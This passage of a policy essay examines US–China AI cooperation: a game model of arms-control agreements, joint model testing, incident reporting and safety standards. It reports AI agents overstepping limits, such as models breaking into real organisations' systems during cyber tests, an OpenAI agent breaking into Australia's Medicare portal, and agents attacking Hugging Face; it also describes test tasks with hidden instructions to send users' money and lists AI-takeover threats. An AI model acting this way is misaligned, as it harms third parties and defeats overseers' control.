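Fast detection helps an agreement survive if rivals change their minds about what AI is worth. If inspectors catch cheating almost immediately, the first cheater gains little, so w stays near 0.5 for two equal rivals and the agreement survives every shock in the table. If detection is slow enough to raise w to 0.7, the agreement survives only the shocks that don't make winning more valuable.

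At U = 1.5, the agreement holds whatever the odds once d is above one third, because even certain victory in a race would then be worth less than 1. In general this happens when d exceeds 1 − 1/U. (Aarne and Petrie print the limit as 1/U, which doesn't follow from their own inequality.)

Joining an agreement is harder than staying in one if one country starts well ahead. A leader with an 80% chance of winning can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from a race, so it refuses to join. If it thought the risk of catastrophe was 20% instead of 10%, it would expect only 0.96 and would join. The other country could also offer concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08 to the leader.

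By this logic, the shrinking American lead should make Washington more willing to cooperate. With a 60% chance of winning, the same country expects only 0.81 from a race. But the two governments may not agree on who is ahead. If each thought it had a 75% chance of winning, both would refuse to cooperate, although at least one would be wrong. New models that make the size of the lead uncertain could easily cause this kind of disagreement.

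If the chips only report cheating, both countries still have plenty of unrestricted computing power, and they could race very fast if the agreement collapsed. If the chips block forbidden work, cheating is harder, but a country that gets around the block gains a larger advantage because its rival is still restricted.

An agreement can recover from a small violation if the cheater hasn't gained much. After finding one secret data centre, though, the other country will wonder whether there are more. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the cheater could win back trust by accepting unusually intrusive inspections for a time, but Coe and Vaynman would expect a frightened government to refuse them.

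The model assumes that losing is as bad as catastrophe, which makes the agreement look more stable than it may be. Most governments would rather live under a rival's dominance than see everyone killed. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on w in the starting example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. The model also assumes that both governments see the danger the same way. In the repeated game a cheater always faces another round, but this race ends, so a country that expects to win outright need not worry about retaliation.

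### When both sides could lose

*Against racing to AGI* makes the case for cooperating with rivals by arguing that d, the risk of catastrophe, is high even for the winner. It names five ways a race could end in disaster:

- AI that its makers fail to control takes power.
- A person or small group uses controllable AI to seize power.
- A country that fears losing the race starts a war to stop it.
- Rapid change causes one disruption after another until society can't recover.
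- Competition leads people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they have lost control.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who doubts that AI will rebel may still worry about a preventive war. The argument also doesn't depend on trusting China. Even an American leader who cared only about American interests and was sure of winning would want to avoid a race that was likely to kill Americans.

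As in a stag hunt, though, leaders on both sides have to see the danger. The shared danger of COVID-19 did not bring them together, and a narrow escape may not either. In November 1983, some Soviet officials may have mistaken a NATO exercise called Able Archer for preparations for a nuclear attack. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* finds it unclear whether such scares made governments much more open to arms control.

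Two governments that feared a catastrophe would have a reason to accept more risk from inspections. But inspecting a data centre would reveal just as much as before, so they would still have to decide what to show each other.

### Agreements take years and new models take months

The group of scientists who worked out how to detect secret nuclear tests took two decades, and Belfield expects that a full set of institutions for AI might take as long. AI advances faster than that. On Epoch's index, the original GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, a rate of about 8 points every ten months. In early 2026 the best open-weight models were 8 points behind the best closed ones, but that gap represented only four months, so progress at the frontier had probably sped up. A few unusually large releases could exaggerate the change.

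The United States and China took 28 months after their first AI talks to agree to hold a new dialogue, almost as long as the time between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

An agreement can become outdated without anyone breaking it. Many proposals, including Belfield's, set limits by the computation used in training, because governments can measure it before a model exists. But better methods let developers build more capable models with the same computation, and some models improve after training by spending more time on each answer. A limit that was safe when diplomats chose it might allow a dangerous model a few years later.

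In July 1963, after years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the partial test ban in less than two weeks. They were able to do so because they left out underground tests, the only ones that would have required inspectors, and underground testing continued for decades. An AI agreement that needed no inspections might be just as quick to negotiate, but it would probably leave out some of the most dangerous work.

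Governments could instead agree on a method for updating the rules. Aarne and Petrie want governments to renegotiate technical limits regularly, and Daley recommends short rounds of joint technical work that begin before any treaty. Regular updates would help an agreement keep up with new models, but they would also give a dissatisfied government more chances to demand better terms, including during a crisis.

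## Joint testing of frontier models

In 2024 the American and British AI institutes tested OpenAI's model o1 together before the company released the full version. Such testing takes a lot of trust, because foreign officials examine a product that isn't yet on sale. The wider network of AI institutes has tried an easier exercise. Several countries run the same tests on a few models, mainly to find out whether the tests are any good.

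### From access to publication

The best-documented joint test is the network's third exercise, published in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

The developer of a closed model decides who may use it and in what version. In the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the institutes tested one closed and one open-weight model as agents. For dangerous subjects, testers also want a version without safeguards, because they can't measure what a model can do if it refuses to answer. NIST reports that developers often supply such versions to its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

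Most of the 158 English tasks on fraud and leaks came from public collections, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent jobs, such as reading a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. In others the danger was accidental. For example, one of the tweets an agent had to post included a password.

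Secret material was not much of a problem, because most of the tasks were public and the agents' tools only imitated real actions. But testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon may involve secret questions, so CAISI's agreements with companies allow for testing in classified settings.

Singapore ran the fraud and leak tests for all participants. The United Kingdom, Australia and the EU ran cyberattack tests on two open models, starting from the same settings and then varying them.

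Two other AI models graded the agents on fraud and leaks, and people checked the grades. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, one grader disagreed with the people about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, usually because the AI graders were too lenient. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that used conversations. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent job, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the agent did harm.

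The institutes published their methods and scores but not the names of the models. This probably made it easier for everyone to take part, but it also means nobody can use the results to decide whether a particular product is safe.

The table gives the likely effects of three shocks on each step, inferred from how the steps work rather than from past disruptions.

| Step | Pandemic | Diplomatic rupture | AI incident |
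|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Little changes if access is online | Special access to unreleased models ends, but open weights stay available | The developer may shut out all outside testers |
| Choice of tasks | Planning slows as staff move to other work | Partners drop cyber and weapons tasks | The latest danger crowds out other subjects |
| Secret material | Staff can't get to secure rooms | Security agencies stop sharing it | Officials classify details of the flaw |
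| Running the test | Remote work continues with fewer people | Each side tests alone | Tests stop until someone fixes the test environment |
| Comparing results | Human checking takes longer | Honest differences look like manipulation | Earlier results become doubtful if the set-up was faulty |
| Publication | Reports come out late | A partner blocks the report or leaks it | Lawyers and security officials hold back details |

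The comparison of scores is especially vulnerable to mistrust. In the cyber tests, the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Friendly institutes that got different scores would look for such a fault, but hostile ones might suspect each other of rigging the test.

### How the network came through 2025

The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, in the last months of the Biden administration. Its pilot exercise used British and Singaporean testing software, and a second exercise followed in February 2025. Early testing showed that small changes in method could greatly change the results.

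By then Donald Trump was back in office. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. About six weeks later, the network published its third exercise, its largest so far. The United States was the only one of the ten members that did not take part. The reason is unclear. The administration may have objected to the exercise, or the institute may have been too busy reorganising.

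The United States stayed in the network, however, and CAISI hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025. After that meeting, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name probably made it easier for Trump's officials to remain involved.

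The members then set out eight points of agreement, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that testers should decide what a test is for before running it and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat it. The members had not settled how much to reveal about tests of dangerous capabilities.

The network still had all ten members in July 2026, when it met in Seoul just after completing its first guidance document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute suggested publishing as much as possible but withholding dangerous datasets and ways around safeguards.

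The network therefore continued through the American reorganisation, at least as a place to meet and agree on methods. It is less clear whether joint testing did, since neither the account of early 2026 nor the one from July mentions a fourth exercise.

China is the most important country outside the network. India isn't a member either, although the network planned to meet at the AI summit India hosted in 2026. The third exercise included tests in Mandarin, Hindi and Telugu, but no Chinese or Indian institutes took part.

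Chinese organisations do their own testing. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) says a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia, a Chinese AI safety organisation, requires tests for extreme risks before a model is released. But China has no duty to share the results with the network, so the network can't give Washington or Beijing information it can trust about the other's unreleased models.

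### What rivals could safely share

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out ways of verifying a treaty. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites this as a precedent for work on AI. It also describes how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

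To judge which AI safety work rivals might be able to do together, Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks. Joint work could make AI more capable in general, or help the rival in particular. It could reveal secrets outside AI, such as the weak points of a country's power grid. It could also let a hostile partner do damage, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

| Area of work | Makes AI in general more capable | Helps the rival in particular | Reveals other secrets | Lets a partner do damage |
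|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They do best because the partners can write down what they all already know, without needing access to each other's models. A government can still try to shape the text to favor its own companies.

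Verification methods are ways to check claims, such as a developer's account of how much computing power it used to train a model. They also do well, because the partners can agree in advance which claims to check, and checking a claim doesn't usually improve the model. But a partner could secretly design a method so that it can fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying people who find flaws. Rivals can do much of this work without entering each other's data centres.

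Infrastructure for safety research includes shared computers and software. Sharing testing software carries little risk, but a partner could use a shared computer cluster to build something dangerous.

Evaluations, including joint testing, are riskier than protocols or verification methods because good testers know how to get the best performance out of a model. For instance, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A rival that learned a new technique like this during a joint test could use it to make its own models more useful. Anyone trying to build a model with a dangerous ability could also use a precise test of that ability to measure their progress.

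How much sensitive information a joint test requires depends largely on its subject. Testing whether a model makes false or biased statements doesn't require national secrets, while testing whether it can attack a particular control system may require detailed knowledge of that system. Rivals could also work together on general evaluation methods, such as how to tell whether a model saw the test questions in training.

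These ratings are the researchers' judgements. They cover only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits, and a protocol might be safe to share because it contains no useful information. A crisis could also change the ratings, since officials who had just suffered a cyberattack would consider far more information sensitive.

Cooperation is also hard to sustain because the work that rivals can share most safely is often the easiest to cancel. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects with China is close to the safest kind of cooperation in the table, but either government could stop it during a quarrel as easily as Beijing cancelled the maritime talks in 2022.

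### When testing caused the trouble

In the summer of 2026, AI models got into real computer systems during cyber tests. The attack on Hugging Face was the largest known case, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute also found incidents in tests that they or their contractors ran.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. An outside company's misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* (2026).

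The British institute had given its agents internet access and turned off some safeguards to find out what they could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that the agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Diario TI counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17. The institute found no evidence that the actions had caused damage. It ended the tests it was running, as Out-Law reports, and promised stricter network controls and live monitoring.

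On 23 July Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, a week before it told the public about the three incidents. On 31 August it announced that the evaluations had resumed, less than six weeks after the halt. Outside testers had to wait longer than Anthropic's staff, whose internal tests stopped only briefly, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

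Outside testing stopped and later resumed, without any dispute between governments. It resumed fairly quickly because Anthropic could identify a technical problem and add safeguards. A diplomatic dispute could not be fixed that way and might have kept testers out for much longer.

Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that outside testers must now meet new conditions to use Anthropic's models with reduced cyber safeguards. They have to keep the models on isolated computers, normally without internet access, check the security of those computers before starting, and watch the models throughout. Anthropic also uses a program that stops a test if a model tries to escape.

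These precautions are sensible, but they make tests less realistic. Testing a model on an isolated computer can't show how it would behave on the open internet, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Small institutes may also struggle to meet the conditions. If only the United States and Britain can afford secure enough facilities, other members of the network will have to rely on what those two tell them.

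### Testing depends on companies' consent

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model in some circumstances, while the United States relies on companies to agree. Its testing center, CAISI, made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that these built on earlier voluntary agreements, which the government renegotiated to fit Trump's AI policy. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Voluntary testing can therefore survive a change of government, at least when the new government also wants it.

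In late May Trump rejected a draft executive order on early access to models, hours before he was due to sign it. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit on 2 June.

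The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* covers models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified testing process. Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to "other trusted partners". This period comes before a limited release, not necessarily before the public release. The order says that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

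The order also does not mention foreign testers. Under it, the government helps developers choose the trusted partners who get early access. An allied institute might be one of them, but American banks and utilities seem more likely because the order's stated aim is to protect critical infrastructure. The order does not stop a company from giving a foreign institute access separately.

Dependence on companies has both dangers and advantages in a crisis. A developer can withdraw its model for its own reasons, as Anthropic did, and its home government may have no power to restore access. But the developer wants to sell its products abroad, so it may keep working with a foreign institute while the two governments are quarrelling. Government pressure could still end that arrangement, especially if officials came to see the model as a military asset.

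### Would a government in crisis admit foreign testers?

The United States and China do not jointly test unreleased models, and a crisis would be a bad time to start. Each side would worry that the other was looking for weaknesses to exploit. After an accident that frightened both governments, they might agree to run the same public test on their own models and exchange the scores. Neither could be sure that the other had reported honestly, but exchanging scores would reveal much less than letting in foreign testers.

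Whether joint testing among allies would survive a crisis probably depends on the model. A government at war would have good reason to keep its newest model from foreigners if its armed forces were using it or if the model could find weaknesses in military networks. Even an ally's institute might leak the results. The institute might also cause an accident, as the British tests showed, and a government already under attack would not want to waste time tracing an intrusion to an ally's laboratory.

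An ally's experts could help if the danger came from the model itself. They might know how to test it in other languages, or have dealt with a similar failure. Their findings would also be more convincing abroad than a reassurance from the developer or its home government. These benefits are greatest after an accident involving a product used in several countries, because each country needs to decide quickly whether to keep using it.

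The British institute was still testing advanced American models in the summer of 2026, more than a year after the US government reorganised its own institute. That is encouraging, but a peacetime policy change is a much milder shock than a war. No AI institute has yet had to ask for a foreign company's newest model while the company's home country was under attack.

If the institutes lost access to closed models, they could still test open-weight ones, which nobody can take back once downloaded. They could study many of the same dangers this way, but some months later than the developers and possibly after a closed model had caused harm.

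## Sharing information about AI incidents

Before another government can act on a warning about an AI accident, someone at the company has to notice what the model did, and the company has to tell its own government. That government decides whether the event is serious enough to pass on and, if it is, notifies the foreign government, whose officials then check the warning. The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about a 2026 case, which show how long some of these steps can take.

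### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates of the events that followed.

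| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells Australia's digital intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
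| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Counting from the American date of the breach, OpenAI's notice came after 84 days.

Detection took about two-thirds of that time. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the breach while searching billions of past agent runs, a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Without that attack, OpenAI might never have done the review. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government hadn't noticed the intrusion either, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an investigation into why.

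OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in the Australian government. It may have used the time to check whether the agent had reached patient records (it found no evidence of this) or to get legal advice. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. at an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and did not confirm the problem until the following Tuesday. They rated its impact low. On 19 September a minister's aide asked whether anyone had told the AI institute. The agency's security chief said no and offered to tell the institute the next week.

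Australia and the United States are close allies, and neither government had any obvious reason to hide the breach from the other. The warning came late because nobody was looking for the problem, the company was slow to report it, and the email went to the wrong people. No American agency appears in the timeline up to 19 September. OpenAI may have told the US government separately, but it warned the Australian government directly. Both countries' AI institutes belong to the same international network, but the Australian institute learned of the breach from its own government.

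The breach was minor, so the case is weak evidence of how fast news of an emergency would spread. Officials would surely have acted faster if a hospital had lost power. But the breach's low severity can't explain the first 54 days of the delay, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach and could not judge how serious it was.

Verification went better. OpenAI explained how the agent had got the server to follow its instructions, and offered supporting evidence. Because the flaw was on Australia's own server, the agency's testers could confirm the flaw without trusting OpenAI. Without OpenAI's records, they could not have checked a claim about the model itself, such as why it had ignored its limits.

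The agency also worried about publicity. Around 18 September, when OpenAI disclosed six incidents in other countries, the security chief said he would ask the company not to announce the Medicare breach without Australia's agreement. Even a friendly government that has done nothing wrong may want to keep an incident secret until it is ready to disclose it.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face knew about the attack on it before OpenAI did. OpenAI's technical report and press accounts date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports on 26 August.

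For four days, the public knew about the attack but OpenAI had not yet traced it to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, the US government could not have warned China during those days, because it would not have known that American agents were responsible. The most useful message would have been a question from China about whether they were. An incident channel that carries only warnings from the country where the model was made would miss cases like this.

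### What companies have to report

Lee and Hedlin point out in their October 2026 article *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. Bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. In September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to find and fix security problems. But the accord does not require them to report these problems to a regulator, and it sets no deadlines. A new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways to report AI incidents, but it cannot make companies use them.

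Other rules do exist, though they differ in who must report and what counts.

| Rules | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Main triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable models to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Deaths, serious harm, serious cyber breaches, disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, since January 2026 | Frontier developers to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, some kinds of deception by a model |
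| New York, from January 2027 | Frontier developers to a state office | 72 hours | Similar to California's |
| China's cybersecurity rules, since November 2025 | Operators of affected networks to the authorities | 1 to 4 hours in most cases | Damage to networks or data above a set level |

Most of these rules probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Nobody was hurt, so it doesn't fit California's definition of an uncontrolled model. The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cyber breach, but this one was small, happened outside Europe and involved a model that OpenAI used internally. A Chinese developer in OpenAI's position might not have had to report either, because China's cybersecurity rules require whoever runs the damaged network to do so.

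Deadlines also don't speed up detection, because they start running only once someone knows enough about an incident to trigger them, as with the 24-hour rule for disease outbreaks. If the EU's five-day deadline had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to Canberra, but the deadline wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before 12 August.

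A report under these rules may also not reach the people who could warn another country. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government but doesn't have to. In China, according to Lee and Hedlin, several ministries and agencies share the oversight of AI, and no specialised body is in charge of its safety. The Chinese government has far more power than the US government to demand information from companies, but that doesn't ensure the right office gets it quickly.

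Since 2021, Chinese law has barred companies and researchers from giving unpublished details of a software flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The rule has a security purpose, but it could make a Chinese company hesitate to write directly to a foreign agency as OpenAI did.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has tried to make incident reports comparable. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. An event that could plausibly have led to harm is an AI hazard. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 items, seven of which are mandatory for reports that follow it. The items include what happened, how bad the harm was and what the AI system was doing.

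With a common form, a Japanese official could read a Canadian report and know what each entry meant. Researchers could count similar incidents across countries and perhaps spot a fault that no single government had noticed. But the OECD framework is voluntary and has no emergency line. China isn't an OECD member, although it could use the form without joining.

### How the US–China channel is meant to work

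The United States and China each officially described the incident channel in a single sentence, announcing only that they had agreed to establish it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sentences. Bessent later said that each government would give notice of serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes.

With the alert threshold still unpublished, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in comments to the news agency AFP whether an "incident" means a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* carries the report). Three specialists gave VOA their own suggestions:

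- Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online resources in either country without permission.
- Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm.
- Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would cover both accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. If an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, she would want word to reach both leaders quickly.

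Triolo's trigger would include a break-in like the one in Australia, while Chan's would leave it out. A low threshold would let the staff practise on small incidents, but they could also miss an urgent warning among trivial ones, since developers and testers found a number of small break-ins in 2026 once they looked. A high threshold would reduce that risk, but staff who had never spoken might have to exchange their first real message during a disaster. The two governments could use both, with a routine monthly list for small incidents and an immediate call for large ones.

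Sisson's second category is harder to put into practice, because a government that had ordered an AI attack would not report it. The channel could still be useful if criminals had carried out the attack, or if the victim wanted to ask whether the other government was involved.

Triolo thinks the channel needs dedicated technical people, who could work in existing AI institutes or in new regulatory bodies. The American institute is the obvious choice for the US, but Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no close equivalent. At the first US–China AI talks, in May 2024, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. In an emergency, an engineer asking what an agent's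 logs show would get little help from a diplomat who had never seen them.

In November, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how the US or Chinese government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November US–China AI dialogue discuss?") that the channel for reporting incidents can't rest on a verbal promise, and that the two countries need to settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what follows if one of them fails to report. Before that, they would have to agree on what a major risk is.

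China and the United States therefore seem to face the same questions, but they had published no answers by the time their leaders met in Shenzhen. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

### What a crisis does to a warning

A chain with many links fails more often than any one of them. Suppose each of the six steps from detection to response works nine times out of ten. A warning then gets all the way through, and produces a response, about 53% of the time. If a crisis reduces each step to three times out of four, the figure falls to about 18%. (These numbers are invented. In practice the same crisis would affect several links together, so the true figures would be somewhat higher.)

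The first danger is legal, because a company that reports a break-in by its own model gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue or prosecute it. During a crisis, damages may be larger and prosecutors less forgiving, so the company's lawyers have more reason to insist on waiting until the facts are certain. Officials can reduce companies' fear of reporting by promising not to use a report against a company that files it promptly. But such a promise is hard to keep if people have died, and an unconditional one would protect reckless companies.

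A government that receives an incident report may not share it with other countries. If its armed forces use the same model, security officials will not want a rival to learn that the model can escape its controls, or what it can break into. The government could limit a warning to which systems are in danger and how to protect them, but preparing one takes time unless someone has already drafted a template and has permission to send the warning.

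The government also has to consider how others will react to the message. If it admits that an American model damaged a Chinese port, Beijing may demand compensation or use the admission in its propaganda. The president's opponents at home may call it an apology. Staying silent looks safer if there is a good chance nobody will trace the damage, but much worse if the victim later finds out.

The receiving government, by contrast, has to decide whether to believe what it is told. A government that had attacked on purpose would also say the damage was an accident, so the claim alone proves almost nothing. Beijing might even suspect that a warning about its power grid was a trick to make it shut something down or reveal which systems it cares about most.

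To be believed, an innocent government has to take a step that would damage an attacker's operation. It could shut down the agents while the other side watches the attack stop, or disclose the network addresses the agents used and the flaws they exploited. The victim can check this information on its own machines, as Services Australia did. An attacker could take the same steps, but it would have to give up the attack and the methods behind it.

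Even a believable message is useful only if someone is free to act on it. In September, Australian security staff had no larger emergency to deal with, yet no one acted on the email for a day and a half. During a real attack, the same inbox might fill with false reports.

### What aviation does differently

For decades, airlines and governments have dealt with some of the problems of sharing information about accidents. Nuclear power has had a treaty on early notification since the Chernobyl disaster. Aviation's rules are older and also let foreign experts take part in the investigation. They are based on the Chicago Convention of 1944, whose Annex 13 covers accidents.

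When an airliner crashes, the country where it came down leads the investigation. As soon as possible, it must notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft. Each may appoint a representative, who can visit the wreckage, see the evidence and bring advisers from the manufacturer. The investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish a final one within a year if they can. Otherwise, they should publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the crash.

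The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Courts and prosecutors can hold their own inquiries, but the rules restrict how they may use cockpit recordings and witness statements. Pilots and manufacturers therefore have somewhat less to fear from telling investigators the truth.

Under rules like these, Australia would have led an inquiry into the Medicare breach. The United States would have had the right to send a representative, with OpenAI's engineers as advisers, and OpenAI would have had to preserve the agent's logs. Nobody would have needed to negotiate access to information during the incident.

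A crash in China tested the aviation system when the country's relations with the United States were poor. On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 dived into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. Because the aircraft was American-made, the US National Transportation Safety Board had a right to take part in the investigation. Its investigators, along with advisers from Boeing and others, arrived within two weeks despite China's strict COVID-19 controls. The board's laboratory in Washington helped extract data from the cockpit voice recorder.

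This cooperation began a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Washington and Beijing were arguing over China's support for Moscow. But China needed technical help, and the United States needed to know whether a fault might bring down any of the thousands of other aircraft of the same type in service. When Beijing cut off military and climate talks that August over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, the crash inquiry was not on its list, although much of the joint laboratory work was probably finished by then.

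The inquiry was much less successful at informing the public. In April 2022 China published a summary of its preliminary report, which found no problem with the aircraft's maintenance, the crew's qualifications or the weather. In May the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the American assessment, reported that someone in the cockpit had deliberately put the aircraft into its dive. The Chinese regulator issued brief statements on the first two anniversaries of the crash without giving a cause. In 2025, more than three years after the crash, it had still not published a final report, and it reportedly refused a request for information, saying disclosure could endanger national security and social stability.

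The rules got American experts into China and gave them access to important evidence, but could not make Beijing publish an embarrassing conclusion. The access mattered more for preventing further crashes, because if the recorders had pointed to a fault in the 737, Boeing and American regulators could have acted without waiting for the Chinese report.

International investigation of air accidents relies on several conditions that AI lacks. A crashed airliner is hard to hide, while an AI agent can enter a server without anyone noticing for months. The Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft, so it doesn't require governments to let foreigners examine a crashed fighter, but a civilian AI product and a military one may use the same model. The wreckage of an aircraft lies in the country that leads the inquiry, whereas most of the evidence about an AI accident is on the developer's computers,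 often in another country.

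## Common safety standards

Decades-old rules already covered American access to the evidence from the China Eastern crash, so officials did not have to negotiate it. A common AI standard could similarly keep working when nobody is meeting or answering calls, which would give it an advantage over an incident channel or a joint test. Only some of today's AI standards are strong enough to do this.

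### Why some standards last

A law stays in force until someone repeals it, so a government distracted by a crisis tends to leave its laws alone while neglecting its pledges, which last only as long as people choose to honour them. Repeal also takes a majority and usually a public argument, which gives the law's supporters time to organise.

A standard can become hard to drop even if no law requires it. A bank can write it into its contract with an AI supplier, and a government can refuse to buy models that don't meet it. Engineers can also build so much around a standard that changing it costs more than keeping it. In the late 1960s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, agreed on sizes for shipping containers. The United States and China kept using the same containers during their trade war because their ports, ships and lorries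 fit no others. Common standards for AI testing could become similarly hard to drop if institutes in many countries wrote their tests for the same software.

How hard a standard is to drop also depends on who wants to drop it. A Chinese company can't ignore its regulators, but the regulators can change a rule without persuading an independent legislature. The table ranks current standards roughly from easiest to hardest to drop.

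| Standard | How a company could drop it | How a government could drop it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit pledges | Stop acting on them | Stop acting on them | Nobody enforces them |
| White House accord | Stop following it and risk a quarrel with the president | Lose interest in it | Six companies have signed; first deadlines on 31 December |
| Company safety frameworks | Publish a weaker version | It has no say unless a law requires a framework | Anthropic loosened its own in February; OpenAI began rewriting its own by August |
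| ISO/IEC standards | Let a certificate lapse | Stop asking suppliers for one | Voluntary, and mostly about management |
| EU code of practice | Withdraw, then find another way to comply with the AI Act | Rewrite it | Most major developers have signed |
| Chinese rules | No lawful way while serving the Chinese public | Issue new rules | Registration is compulsory; guidance on extreme risks is not |
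| US state laws | No lawful way while they apply to it | Repeal them, or override them with a federal law | California's is in force; New York's starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | No lawful way while selling in the EU | Pass a new law through the Parliament and the member states | Duties on general-purpose models apply; high-risk duties don't yet |

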